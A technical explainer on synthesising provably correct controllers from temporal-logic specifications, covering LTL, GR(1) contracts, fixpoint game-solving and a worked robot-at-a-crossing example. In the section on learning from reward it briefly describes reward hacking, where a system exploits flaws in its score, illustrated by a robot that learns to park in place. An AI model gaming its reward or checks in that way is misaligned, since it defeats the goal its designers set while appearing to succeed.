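# Synthesising rule-based controllers from goals and safety contracts

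## Hand-written rules and the alternative of synthesis

A rule-based controller is a program that uses if-then rules to choose each action of an autonomous agent, such as a delivery robot or a self-driving car. Each rule has the form "if this condition holds, take this action", and the condition may refer to sensor readings, stored memory or both. Software agents can use such rules too. *AutoSpec* (2026) gives the example of a rule that blocks a language-model agent's destructive file operations unless they target temporary files.

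Engineers usually write such rules by hand. In reactive synthesis, they instead specify the agent's goals, the conditions it must never violate, and their assumptions about its surroundings. An algorithm then computes a controller that provably meets these requirements, or proves that no controller can.

### Why engineers write rules

Rules are explicit, so people can read and check them. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, argues that systems built from logical statements and rules are easier to inspect and verify than neural networks, though encoding the knowledge takes work. For safety-critical systems, Luckcuck recommends using rules for high-level decisions and confining learned components to tasks such as image classification, which few people can express in logic. Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano (2026), in *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis,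 Verification, and Evaluation*, say rules are still used in this kind of work for much the same reason, because engineers can observe the behaviour at run time and subject it to formal proof.

Robotics engineers often arrange their rules in a finite state machine, which is a set of modes with conditions for switching between them. Another common arrangement is the behaviour tree, a hierarchy of conditions and actions that the robot repeatedly re-evaluates from the root. Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems*, describe behaviour trees as modular and readable, but note that a classical tree typically contains only the checks and recovery routines its designer put there. If a design-time assumption stops holding during operation, the tree may have no branch for the new situation.

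### How rule sets fail

The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) entered Alice, a modified Ford van, in two robot driving competitions. In the 2005 race, a central supervisory module was responsible for detecting faults and recovering from them. Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2008), in *Distributed Mission and Contingency Management for the DARPA Urban Challenge*, attribute the team's defeat mainly to certain combinations of faults that this module could not handle. The module had grown so complex that the team struggled to verify it, and these gaps remained.

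For the 2007 race, the team spread the supervision over several modules. A hand-written state machine now decided which traffic rules to relax when something blocked the road. *Situational Reasoning for Road Driving in an Urban Environment* (Du Toit, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, 2008) describes its ten states for road driving, each of which combines driving or stopping, a permission to pass or reverse, and a required clearance around obstacles. In the first qualifying run on one course, Alice had to leave the start area through an alley too narrow for the normal clearance. The state machine correctly lowered the clearance, but the intersection logic then took over and reset it, and the path planner again found no way through. This happened three times, and Alice spent nine minutes in the start area. Lowering the clearance and having a separate mode for intersections were both reasonable,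 but they did not work together.

Changing the rules caused new problems. Allowing Alice to reverse helped when it had stopped too close to an obstacle, but it also made possible a loop of backing up, finding a path, driving forward, detecting the obstacle and backing up again. The team added transitions to break out of the loop. After the first run, the team made the smallest clearance the default and deleted the transitions that had dealt with clearance. Alice then finished the course in a little over 23 minutes, but the change had removed a safety margin, and the vehicle now relied on a separate module to slow it down near obstacles. Rehan and colleagues note that in large rule sets, even a minor change can force revisions to many interdependent rules, and human experts have to keep track of them all.

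The most dangerous incident came on a course with live traffic, where Alice stuttered in the middle of an intersection and almost caused a collision. According to Wongpiromsarn (2010), in *Formal Methods for Design and Verification of Embedded Control Systems*, the planner produced a path with a sharp left turn. To protect the steering system, the low-level controller limited the rate of steering at low speed, so the van drifted off the path. The obstacle-avoidance system responded by braking, which brought the van back to a low speed, and the cycle repeated. Thousands of hours of simulation and more than 300 miles of field testing had not revealed the fault.

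### A robot at a crossing

The same kind of trouble appears in an example small enough to check by hand. A robot moves along three cells in a row, A, B and C, by at most one cell per step. B is a crossing that people may occupy. At each step, the environment first fixes whether B will be occupied, then the robot sees this and picks its next cell. The robot must never be in B while B is occupied, and it must visit A and C again and again.

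Suppose the robot starts in A with B free. Its controller stores a target, at first C, and switches to the opposite end on each arrival. An engineer might write two rules, with the first taking priority:

1. If B will be occupied, stay where you are.
2. Otherwise, move one cell towards the target.

Rule 1 looks like plain caution, and for a robot waiting in A or C it is. But let B be free at step 1, so that the robot enters it, and let people arrive at step 2. Rule 1 now holds the robot in place, in the middle of the crossing with people around it. The engineer was thinking of a robot in front of the crossing and missed the case of a robot already on it. An obvious patch is a further rule that overrides the other two:

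- Retreat rule: if the robot is in B and B will be occupied, go back to the cell it came from.

The robot now never shares B with anyone, but it does not always fulfil its other duty. The following run shows this, with people walking onto the crossing at every second step.

| Step | B at this step | Rule that applies | Robot's next cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | free | rule 2 | B |
| 2 | occupied | retreat rule | A |
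| 3 | free | rule 2 | B |
| 4 | occupied | retreat rule | A |

If the pattern continues, the robot never reaches C, although B is free half of the time. Random tests would be unlikely to reveal this. If a coin toss decides at each step whether people occupy B, the robot retreats ten times in a row in only about one case in a thousand, so an observer would see only occasional hesitation. The engineer can fix the problem by making the robot always continue from B towards its target, since it then reaches the far side at the next step whatever the people do. But the engineer has to think of this fix and then make sure that no other pattern of arrivals defeats the new version.

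### What synthesis computes

Synthesis addresses that last worry by calculation. The environment is everything the controller does not decide, including pedestrians and other vehicles, and the algorithm treats it as an opponent that may do anything the assumptions allow. The specification formally states the assumptions, safety conditions and goals, usually in a temporal logic, which is a logic for statements about sequences of states.

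*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes invariant goals, which an agent must maintain continuously, from transient goals, which guide it towards a target. Synthesis theory similarly distinguishes safety properties from liveness properties. "Never in B while B is occupied" is a safety property, so any violation shows after finitely many steps. "Visit A and C again and again" is a liveness property. No finite recording can prove a violation of it, because the robot might still cross after the recording stops, so testing is a weak way to check such goals.

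Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* gives the definitions mathematically. The environment sets the input variables and the controller sets the output variables. At the crossing, one input records whether B will be occupied, and the outputs encode the robot's next cell. A specification is the set of acceptable infinite sequences of input and output values. A strategy is a function f that assigns an output f(w) to every finite input history w. It wins if every infinite input sequence, combined with the outputs f produces for it, belongs to the specification.

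After n steps the crossing has 2ⁿ possible input histories, so nobody could store a strategy as a list of responses to every history. For the usual specification logics, however, a side that can win the game can also win it with finite memory. The crossing robot needs only its current cell and one bit for the target.

A specification is realisable if some controller satisfies it against every behaviour of the environment that the assumptions permit. Without any assumptions, the crossing specification is not realisable, because people could occupy B forever and a robot in A would never reach C. It becomes realisable once the engineer assumes that B always becomes free again. The specification is then a contract, which pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee that the agent must keep while the assumption holds.

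Requirements can also clash. The coffee machine in Finkbeiner's *Tutorial* must brew for the next two cycles once someone presses the start button, and must stop brewing immediately and permanently once someone presses the power button. If a user presses start and then power, the machine cannot meet both requirements. Someone who writes rules by hand may discover such a clash only in operation, whereas synthesis exposes it before anything runs. The robot framework in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) generates no controller if it cannot guarantee the task, and the engineer can take this as a sign of a problem in the task description.

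### Verification, planning and learning from reward

Verification checks whether a finished program meets its specification. A model checker, the standard tool for finite systems, could find the alternating pattern that defeats the retreat rule, but the engineer would then have to repair the rules and check them again. In *Reactive Synthesis*, Piterman (2022) asks why engineers who can verify a system don't go directly from the specification to a system that is correct by construction. Part of the answer is that synthesis can require much more computation. For specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), model checking needs memory that grows polynomially, while Finkbeiner explains that the automaton required for synthesis can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

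Neither method can show whether the specification is right. Luckcuck distinguishes verification from validation, which checks whether the product fulfils its intended purpose. If the engineer forgets to require visits to C, a robot that stays in A forever is correct by either method.

Planning, in the narrow sense, produces one sequence of actions in advance. Yin, Gao and Yu (2024), in *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, tie the choice of method to the model of the system. If every action has exactly one outcome, a fixed sequence is enough, and the robot does not need to observe its surroundings while executing it. At a crossing that nobody else uses, the robot could repeat the sequence A, B, C, B forever, but this plan would fail if a pedestrian arrived at the wrong moment. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for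 robot planning and control*, describe how a graph search finds plans of this form, which consist of a finite opening followed by a cycle.

When an action can have several outcomes, the controller must react to what it observes. Reactive synthesis guarantees that the system meets its specification in every run the environment can produce. If the model also includes probabilities, engineers can accept a weaker guarantee, such as meeting the specification with probability at least 1 − ε for some small ε.

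In learning from reward, or reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a numerical score and the system adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase that score. This can work where nobody knows how to write the decision down. But the score is only a stand-in for the goal. Rehan and colleagues describe reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in the score to do well on it while violating the goal. If the crossing robot earned one point for every step in A or C, it would learn to park in A. A better score removes that flaw, but good results in training still do not prove that the robot will behave correctly under arrival patterns that were absent from training. Synthesis provides that proof if the engineer can write down a model and the world behaves as the model allows.

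### From Church's problem to robots

In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church posed the problem of constructing a system that turns an endless stream of inputs into a stream of outputs satisfying a given logical specification. Church did not explicitly limit the problem to finite-state systems. *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025) attributes that restriction to the work of Büchi and Landweber, who solved the finite-state case in 1969 by treating it as a game between system and environment. Michael Rabin found another solution using automata that read infinite trees. Both methods took specifications in monadic second-order logic, and no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the complexity of translating that logic into automata. Larry Stockmeyer examined this step in his 1974 thesis and concluded that "any attempt to find an efficient algorithm for the problem is foredoomed".

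Amir Pnueli's introduction of temporal logic for specifying reactive systems revived the problem in the 1980s and reduced the time required to doubly exponential, which was still too slow for most uses. In 2006 Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar published a method for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), a restricted form of LTL specification. The course notes in Caltech's *EECI 2020* (2020) present it as the main special case that takes only polynomial time. Robotics researchers adopted it almost at once. *Where's Waldo?* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2007) showed how to compose robot controllers automatically from temporal-logic tasks that depend on sensor readings, and their longer 2009 paper covers instructions such as "If you see Mika, go to room P3, otherwise stay where you are". At Caltech, Alice's near-collision led Wongpiromsarn to develop synthesis methods for autonomous driving.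 Hardware designers used synthesis for an arbiter on a standard on-chip bus. The first competition between synthesis tools, in 2014, used roughly 500 benchmark problems. Tumova and colleagues still list GR(1) among the ways to keep the computation manageable for robots, and they count scale and imperfect models of the world among the main obstacles to wider use.

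## Writing the goal and the safety contract in temporal logic

Before an algorithm can compute a controller for the crossing robot, an engineer has to turn sentences such as "never in B while B is occupied" into formulas. Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds them from atomic propositions, which are statements that are either true or false at each step. The crossing needs four: occ, which is true when people occupy B, and inA, inB and inC, which are true when the robot is in cell A, B or C respectively. The connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then) combine propositions within a step, and temporal operators connect a step with later ones.

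### The operators of LTL

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite run, which gives the truth value of every proposition at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on.

| Operator | When it holds at a step | Example at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| ○φ, "next" | φ holds at the following step | inA → ○(inA ∨ inB): from A, the robot can only stay or enter B |
| □φ, "always" | φ holds now and at every later step | □¬(inB ∧ occ): the robot never shares B with people |
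| ◇φ, "eventually" | φ holds now or at some later step | ◇inC: the robot reaches C at some point |
| φ U ψ, "until" | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that | ¬inB U ¬occ: B becomes free, and the robot stays out until then |
| φ W ψ, "weak until" | φ U ψ holds, or φ holds forever | ¬inB W ¬occ: the robot stays out of B for as long as people occupy it |

The basic operators are "next" (○) and "until" (U). φ U ψ holds at step i if ψ holds at some step k ≥ i and φ holds at every step j with i ≤ j < k. ◇φ is short for true U φ, and □φ is short for ¬◇¬φ. Many authors write X, G and F for ○, □ and ◇.

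The order of nested operators matters. □◇inC means that at every step, the robot will be in C then or later, so it visits C infinitely often. ◇□inC means that from some step on, the robot stays in C forever. The position of a negation also matters, and even experts sometimes get it wrong. Tumova and colleagues write ¬□epoxy for an office robot that must avoid an epoxy floor, but this formula only requires the robot to be off the epoxy at some step. The formula they need is □¬epoxy, which requires the robot to be off the epoxy at every step.

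Engineers also have to decide what counts as a step. The same office robot must go to the meeting room right after every visit to the kitchen, which Tumova and colleagues write as □(kitchen → ○room). If a new step begins only when some proposition changes, the robot may stay in the kitchen for any length of time. If a step is one second, the robot must be in the meeting room one second later. At the crossing, a step is one move of the people followed by one move of the robot.

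### Safety and liveness

Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, call a formula a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning, every continuation of which also violates it. Roy, Tabuada and Majumdar (2010), in *Safety-Guarantee Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, call such a beginning a bad prefix. For □¬(inB ∧ occ), a prefix is bad if the robot and people are in B together at some step. Bloem and colleagues call a formula a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into an infinite run that satisfies it. □◇inC is a liveness property because the robot can always cross later.

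Roy and colleagues observe that specifications in robotics and embedded systems usually combine a complex safety part with a simple goal, as in reaching a place while avoiding obstacles. Their tool therefore accepts a safety formula and a separate goal. The safety formula may use only "next" and "weak until" as temporal operators, and may negate only atomic propositions. Any such formula expresses a safety property.

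Some formulas combine safety and liveness. The robot can violate ¬inB U ¬occ in finite time by entering B before people have left. But the formula also fails if people never leave B, even if the robot keeps waiting. With the weak until, only the robot's moves can cause a violation.

### Contracts

An engineer cannot always remove the other side's part so easily. Whether the robot can visit C again and again depends on people leaving B, and a contract makes this dependence explicit. Westman and Nyberg (2018) trace contracts back to software specification, where a precondition must hold when a routine starts and the routine then establishes a postcondition.

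A controller runs on without end, so its contract has to cover whole runs. Nuzzo, Finn and colleagues, in *Contract-Based Design of Control Protocols for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, define a contract as a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours, the assumption and the guarantee. (This A is a set, not the robot's cell.) Let M be the set of behaviours that a component can produce. The component satisfies the contract if

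M ∩ A ⊆ G,

so every behaviour of the component that meets the assumption must also meet the guarantee. Behaviours outside A do not count against the component. Adding all of them to the guarantee, which turns G into G ∪ ¬A, therefore changes nothing about which components pass. In LTL, with φᵉ for the assumption and φˢ for the guarantee, the enlarged guarantee is the implication φᵉ → φˢ. Synthesis is then the search for a component that satisfies it.

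The component has to meet the guarantee only when the assumption holds, because many useful guarantees are impossible without an assumption. In *Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models*, D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues (2010) specify a factory in which a robot arm moves two kinds of product between an oven, a drill and a press. The arm must follow the right order of tools for each product, never have the drill and the press working at once, and never postpone either product forever. Their algorithm determines that no controller can guarantee all this, because raw parts might stop arriving. When they add the assumption that parts of both kinds arrive infinitely often, it finds a controller.

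Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, point out that once the environment breaks an assumption, the specification no longer constrains the controller. They also warn that engineers may choose assumptions because they make the specification realisable rather than because they describe the real environment. In the extreme case, no environment can meet the assumption, so every component satisfies the contract, even a useless one. Nuzzo and colleagues call such a contract incompatible and test for it separately.

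### The GR(1) form

GR(1), the restricted form of LTL with cheaper synthesis, keeps the division into assumptions and guarantees but allows only three kinds of condition on each side:

- **Initial conditions**, θᵉ for the environment and θˢ for the controller, restrict the values at step 0.
- **Step conditions**, ρᵉ and ρˢ, restrict how one step may follow another. They form the safety part. ρᵉ may refer to all current values and to the next inputs. ρˢ may also refer to the next outputs, because the controller moves second and already knows the new inputs.
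- **Recurring conditions**, J₁ᵉ to Jₘᵉ and J₁ˢ to Jₙˢ, must each hold infinitely often. They contain no temporal operators and form the liveness part.

Bloem and colleagues join these into one formula with three parts, all of which must hold. The formula uses the past-time operator H ("historically"), where Hφ means that φ has held at every step so far, including the present one.

1. θᵉ → θˢ
2. θᵉ → □(Hρᵉ → ρˢ)
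3. (θᵉ ∧ □ρᵉ) → ((□◇J₁ᵉ ∧ … ∧ □◇Jₘᵉ) → (□◇J₁ˢ ∧ … ∧ □◇Jₙˢ))

The first part requires the controller to start correctly if the environment does. The second requires the controller to obey its step conditions for as long as the environment has obeyed its own. The third covers the recurring goals, which the controller must meet only if the environment keeps all its assumptions for the whole run.

Researchers call this the strict reading, in contrast to a plain implication from all the assumptions to all the guarantees. Under the plain implication, a controller may break a safety condition if the environment is certain to break an assumption later. Bloem and colleagues illustrate the difference with two counters. The environment must increase one at every step and the controller must increase the other, so each side must fail when its counter reaches its limit. If the environment's limit is 10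 and the controller's is 5, the controller fails first. The plain implication is still realisable, because the environment eventually fails too, but the strict formula is not. If the limits are swapped, both are realisable.

Their second example involves recurring conditions. The environment must keep an input switched on, and the controller may assume that input and output agree infinitely often. In return, the controller must always copy the input to its output and also switch the output off infinitely often. These guarantees clash when the input stays on. Under the plain implication, the controller can still win by always setting the output to the opposite of the input. This breaks the copying rule, but it also prevents the environment from meeting the assumption that the two agree. The strict reading forbids this strategy and makes the specification unrealisable, which alerts the engineer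 to the clash.

If an engineer wants the plain implication, a GR(1) algorithm can handle it with two extra memory bits that record whether each side has broken an initial or step condition. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) recommends solving a specification under both readings and comparing the results as a sanity check. Even under the strict reading, a controller may be able to force the environment to break an assumption without first violating a safety condition itself. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) gives the example of a system that does this by never giving grants.

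### The crossing as a GR(1) specification

The crossing's only input is occ, and its outputs are inA, inB and inC. The full specification is short:

| Condition | Environment (people) | Controller (robot) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | ¬occ | inA ∧ ¬inB ∧ ¬inC |
| At every step | none | ○(exactly one of inA, inB, inC) |
| | | inA → ○(inA ∨ inB) |
| | | inC → ○(inC ∨ inB) |
| | | ○¬(inB ∧ occ) |
| Infinitely often | ¬occ | inA |
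| | | inC |

The robot can reach every cell from B in one move, so B needs no movement rule. The recurring assumption □◇¬occ means that B is clear infinitely often.

The hand-written controllers from the crossing example do not meet the specification in this table. With only the two original rules, the robot can break the last step condition. Adding the retreat rule makes it obey every step condition, but it can then violate the recurring guarantee inC even when the people satisfy their assumption. A robot that always continues from B towards its target meets the whole specification.

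This specification places no step conditions on people, so they can never break one. Under the strict reading, the robot must therefore always stay out of B while it is occupied, even if the people never leave and the robot never reaches C. If someone is already standing in B when the robot is switched on, the initial assumption fails, so all three parts of the formula hold automatically and the robot has no obligations. Since the robot starts in A, the engineer could delete this assumption without losing anything.

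If an engineer instead assumed □¬occ, that B is always free, the specification would also be realisable, by a robot that repeats A, B, C, B without checking whether B is occupied. But the first pedestrian in B would violate the assumption, and the specification would then require nothing of the robot, not even that it avoid driving into people. Georgescu and colleagues discuss the same choice for an arbiter, which decides which of two devices may use a shared connection. The original specification assumed that the arbiter is always active. Replacing "always" with "infinitely often" allows periods of inactivity and keeps every guarantee.

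Under the weaker assumption, people may block B for a million steps and still satisfy □◇¬occ, so the specification cannot guarantee that the robot will reach C by any particular time.

### Tasks that end

The shuttling robot's task never ends, but many tasks do, such as carrying a single parcel from A to C. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi examine LTLf, which has the same syntax as LTL but describes finite runs. The same formula can have a considerably different meaning in LTLf than in LTL.

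On a finite run, ○φ requires that a next step exists, so the rule inC → ○(inC ∨ inB) would prevent any run from ending in C. The engineer has to use a "weak next" operator instead, which holds automatically at the last step.

On a finite trace, □◇φ and ◇□φ both mean only that φ holds at the last step, so neither can express a recurring goal. If the engineer copied □◇inA and □◇inC from the shuttling robot, the parcel robot would have to finish in A and C at once. The right goal for it is ◇inC.

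On finite runs, the assumption about people, □◇¬occ, would likewise only mean that B is free at the last step. It is more natural to interpret the assumption over infinite runs and the goal over finite ones. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues (2023) study such combinations of LTLf goals with GR(1) conditions in *Finite-trace and generalized-reactivity specifications in temporal synthesis*.

Synthesis from LTLf takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as it does from LTL. But De Giacomo and Vardi show in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* that it avoids the most awkward step, making automata over infinite runs deterministic. *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025) counts LTLf and GR(1) as the two major successes of reactive synthesis so far. It also develops solvers for LTLf+, a form of LTL that builds properties of infinite runs from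 LTLf formulas, so that techniques for finite tasks can be used for endless ones.

### Probabilities, quantities and costs

GR(1) cannot express everything that LTL can. Bloem and colleagues note that it cannot express several separate requirements of the form "if this happens infinitely often, then that must too". Suppose the crossing robot must also recharge infinitely often, provided the charger is free infinitely often. GR(1) puts both assumptions on one side of a single implication and all the goals on the other, so if someone blocks the charger forever, the robot no longer has to visit A and C either.

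In LTL, propositions are only true or false and time is only a count of steps. Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces propositions with comparisons of real-valued signals and attaches time intervals to the operators. If d is the robot's distance in metres from the nearest person, □(d − 2 ≥ 0) requires the robot to stay at least two metres away, and ◇ with the interval [0, 60] requires something to happen within 60 seconds. STL also gives each run a robustness value, which measures how well the run satisfies a formula. For □(d − 2 ≥ 0), it is the smallest value of d − 2 during the run, so a closest approach of 2.5 metres gives 0.5. A negative value indicates a violation. According to Tumova and colleagues, synthesis from STL is undecidable in general. Metric temporal logic is a compromise that has time intervals but keeps true-or-false propositions.

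Engineers can use probabilistic computation tree logic to write requirements about probabilities. Its formulas describe trees of possible futures and suit robots with unreliable sensors or motors. Weighted STL adds priorities among requirements. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) extends LTLf with measures of quality, so that an algorithm can search for the best controller among those that work.

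Engineers can also divide a problem between formalisms. Nuzzo and colleagues used 20 LTL formulas and 2 STL formulas to specify a controller that reroutes electric power in an aircraft after faults. They handled probability outside the logic, calculating from the failure rates of generators and rectifiers that the chance of losing all of either kind is about 10⁻¹⁰. They then wrote the LTL assumption that at least one of the three generators and one of the two rectifiers always works. Synthesis from the LTL part took about two seconds and produced a controller with 113 states. They used STL to limit how long an essential supply line may go without power, and checked this requirement on simulated runs. The timing requirement therefore has weaker support than the switching logic, which is correct by construction.

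### Patterns and structured English

Few engineers write temporal logic fluently, so researchers collect recurring requirements as specification patterns, which are templates with a fixed meaning. In the common response pattern, □(request → ◇grant), the engineer only fills in the request and the grant. *Spectra* (2019), which presents a specification language for reactive systems, notes that GR(1) can express most of the patterns in the well-known catalogue by Dwyer and colleagues.

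Some patterns must be translated into GR(1) form. Response is not in this form, because a recurring condition may not contain ◇. A tool can add a Boolean variable that turns on when a request is waiting and off when the grant comes, and require this variable to be off infinitely often. The lift specification by Bloem and colleagues does not need the extra variable. A pressed button stays on until the lift arrives, so it is enough to require, for each floor, that infinitely often the button is off or the lift is there. With patterns, engineers do not have to find such encodings themselves. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) reports a case study that added patterns to the GR(1) language and used them to develop two variants of a controller for a Lego robot.

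Instead of writing formulas, the engineer can use structured English, a limited grammar in which each sentence has exactly one translation into logic. Tumova and colleagues mention LTLMoP, a tool that accepts robot goals in this form, and note growing interest in using language models to translate unrestricted English.

Other researchers design a small language for one kind of application. *PuRSUE* (Bersani, Soldo and colleagues, 2020) lets developers describe a robot's surroundings, any people there whose actions it cannot control, and missions with time limits, such as delivering medicine within 60 seconds of a request. The tool translates the description into timed game automata, which are state machines with clocks and two opposing players, and searches for a controller. Across 13 scenarios, the descriptions needed less than 19% as many elements as the automata. This probably overstates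 the saving, because the tool generated those automata and an expert might write smaller ones by hand. The tool found a controller in ten scenarios, showed that two had none, and ran out of memory in the other.

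## Solving the game between controller and environment

The two columns of the crossing specification describe two players. The environment decides whether people will occupy B, the robot replies with a move, and this repeats forever. The controller wins if the resulting run satisfies the specification, and otherwise the environment wins. The algorithm finds out whether a controller exists by computing the states from which the controller can force a win.

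### The game graph

*Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard model. Two players move a token along the edges of a graph. Each vertex belongs to one player, who chooses the next edge whenever the token is there. The token's path is called a play, and a winning condition divides the plays into wins and losses. In the basic version, nothing is random and both players see every move.

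At the crossing, write A0 for "the robot is in A and B is free" and A1 for "the robot is in A and people occupy B", and likewise for the other cells. Five states are safe: A0, A1, B0, C0 and C1. The sixth, B1, is the one the robot must never enter. Once the people have moved, the robot's step conditions leave it these choices:

| Robot's present cell | Next cell if B will be free | Next cell if B will be occupied |
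|---|---|---|
| A | A or B | A |
| B | A, B or C | A or C |
| C | B or C | C |

### Forcing the next step

All the computations in this section repeat one operation. For a set of states S, the controllable predecessor CPre(S) is the set of states from which the controller can force the next state into S. Maderbacher and Bloem (2025), in *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis*, give a definition that, in the notation used so far, reads:

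CPre(S) = { s : for every next input i that ρᵉ permits from s, there is a next output o that ρˢ permits, such that the state (i, o) is in S }

"For every" comes before "there is" because the environment moves first and the controller may adapt its output to the input. The safety conditions need no separate check because ρˢ includes them and so excludes forbidden moves.

Take S = {C0, C1}, the states with the robot in C. A robot in C can stay there, and a robot in B can move to C whether or not people arrive. A robot in A cannot reach C in one step. So CPre(S) = {B0, C0, C1}.

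The controller can sometimes force the next state into a set without being able to force any single member of that set. From A0, the robot cannot guarantee B0, because people may occupy B, and it cannot guarantee A1, because B may be free. But it can force {A1, B0} by entering B if B will be free and staying in A otherwise.

The definition also lets a controller win by forcing the environment into a state where it has no permitted input. In such a state, "for every next input" holds automatically, so the state belongs to CPre(S) for every S, even the empty set. This problem does not arise at the crossing, because people there always have both moves.

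### Staying safe and reaching a goal

Suppose the robot only has to avoid bad states. The algorithm starts with Z as the set of all safe states and removes every state that is not in CPre(Z), because from such a state the environment can force the play out of Z. The removal may leave other states without a safe continuation, so the algorithm repeats it until nothing changes. The final set is the largest one in which the controller can stay forever. In symbols it is

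νZ. (Safe ∩ CPre(Z)),

where ν ("nu") stands for the greatest fixpoint, the largest set that a further pass leaves unchanged.

At the crossing, the first pass removes nothing, so all five safe states remain. A slower robot, however, has to stay in B for one more step after entering it. People may arrive during that step, so the first pass removes the state in which the robot has just entered B. The robot can then stay safe only by never leaving A or C.

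Staying in A forever is also a perfectly safe strategy for the faster robot, so the algorithm needs a second computation to get it to C. This one starts from the goal and works outwards. Y begins as the empty set. Each pass adds the goal states and all states in CPre(Y), from which the controller can force the play one step closer. The result is

μY. (Goal ∪ CPre(Y)),

where μ ("mu") stands for the least fixpoint. Researchers call this set the attractor of the goal.

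For the goal inC, the first pass gives {C0, C1}, the second adds B0, and the third adds nothing. From A0 and A1, people can keep the robot out of B by occupying it at every step, so neither state is in the attractor. This is why the crossing specification is unrealisable without an assumption about the people, as noted earlier.

### The GR(1) fixpoint

A GR(1) controller has to reach several goals again and again, and it is excused if the environment breaks a recurring assumption. The algorithm handles this by nesting three fixpoints. For each goal Jⱼˢ it computes a set Zⱼ, the states from which the controller can win if it pursues that goal next:

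Zⱼ = μY. ⋃ᵢ νX. [ (Jⱼˢ ∩ CPre(Zⱼ₊₁)) ∪ CPre(Y) ∪ (¬Jᵢᵉ ∩ CPre(X)) ]

Here j runs over the n goals, with Z₁ following Zₙ, and i runs over the m recurring assumptions. Each formula J stands for the set of states that satisfy it. The algorithm finds the largest sets Z₁ to Zₙ that satisfy all n equations together. It starts with every Zⱼ equal to the set of all states and shrinks these sets until they stop changing.

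Each layer has its own job:

- **X, waiting.** The innermost layer finds states in which the controller can afford to make no progress. In these states some assumption Jᵢᵉ is false, and the controller can keep the play among such states unless it gets a chance to move on. If the play stays there forever, Jᵢᵉ does not hold infinitely often, and the environment has broken its side of the contract.
- **Y, progress.** The middle layer works outwards from the goal like an attractor, but each round may also add a waiting region.
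- **Z, repetition.** The outer layer accepts a goal state only if the controller can continue from it towards the next goal. Without this layer, a robot could reach C and be stuck there.

### The crossing by hand

The crossing has one recurring assumption, ¬occ, and two goals, inA and inC. Start with both Z sets equal to the five safe states and compute the set for the goal inC. The robot can continue safely from C0 and C1, so both count as goal states. The middle layer then grows in three rounds:

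| Round | Y after the round | Why the new states belong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C0, C1 | The robot is at the goal. |
| 2 | A1, B0, C0, C1 | From B0, the robot can move to C whatever the people do. From A1, it can wait until B is free and then enter. |
| 3 | A0, A1, B0, C0, C1 | From A0, the robot can make sure that the next state is B0 or A1. |

In round 2, the algorithm uses the assumption "B is clear infinitely often" to admit A1. The inner layer starts with X as all five states. B0, C0 and C1 stay because they are in CPre(Y) for the Y of round 1. A0 drops out because B is free there and the robot cannot force a move into {C0, C1}. B is occupied in A1, so the waiting term applies, provided the next state is again in X. If B stays occupied, the robot waits and the next state is A1. If B becomes free, the robot enters and the next state is B0. Both are in X, so A1 stays. People can hold the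 robot in A1 forever only by occupying B forever, which violates the assumption.

A1 failed the same test in round 1 because B0 was not yet in the set, so the robot had nowhere useful to go when B became free.

The map is symmetrical, so the computation for inA also ends with all five states. Neither Z set has shrunk, so the outer layer is stable after one pass, and the controller wins from every safe state, including the initial state A0.

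If the engineer deletes the assumption, the waiting term disappears and the set for inC stops growing at {B0, C0, C1}, the plain attractor. A state counts as a goal state for inA only if the robot can force the play from there into {B0, C0, C1}. People can prevent this from both A0 and A1, so the set for inA is empty. In the next pass, C0 and C1 no longer count as goal states for inC, so that set becomes empty too. Even a robot that starts in B loses, because although it can always reach either end, people can then keep it there by occupying B at every step.

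The rounds also show why the hand-written retreat rule fails. Whenever B is free, the environment's assumption holds, and the robot must move to a state from an earlier round. B0 entered in round 2, and C0 and C1 in round 1, so moving to C makes progress. Retreating to A1 leads to another round 2 state, and the robot can repeat this forever.

### What the result guarantees

Let W be the set of winning states that the algorithm computes. The specification is realisable exactly when, for every initial input that θᵉ allows, there is an initial output that θˢ allows such that the resulting state is in W. The theorem has two halves:

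- **Soundness.** If the condition holds, the algorithm returns a controller, and every run of that controller in the model satisfies the GR(1) formula in its strict reading.
- **Completeness.** If the condition fails, no controller satisfies the formula in the model, however large it is and however much it remembers.

Soundness follows from the layers. While the controller pursues a goal, each step either takes it to an earlier round or leaves it in a region where some assumption is false. There are finitely many rounds, so the controller either eventually reaches the goal or waits forever while one assumption stays false. In the second case, it doesn't have to reach the goal. After reaching a goal, it pursues the next one.

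Completeness relies on determinacy, which means that from every state, one of the two players has a winning strategy. *Solving Streett and Emerson-Lei Games with Universal Trees* (Hausmann, Jurdzinski and Piterman, 2026) states this for a wide class of games that includes this one. If a state is outside W, the environment therefore has a strategy that defeats every controller, and engineers use such strategies to find out what is wrong with a specification.

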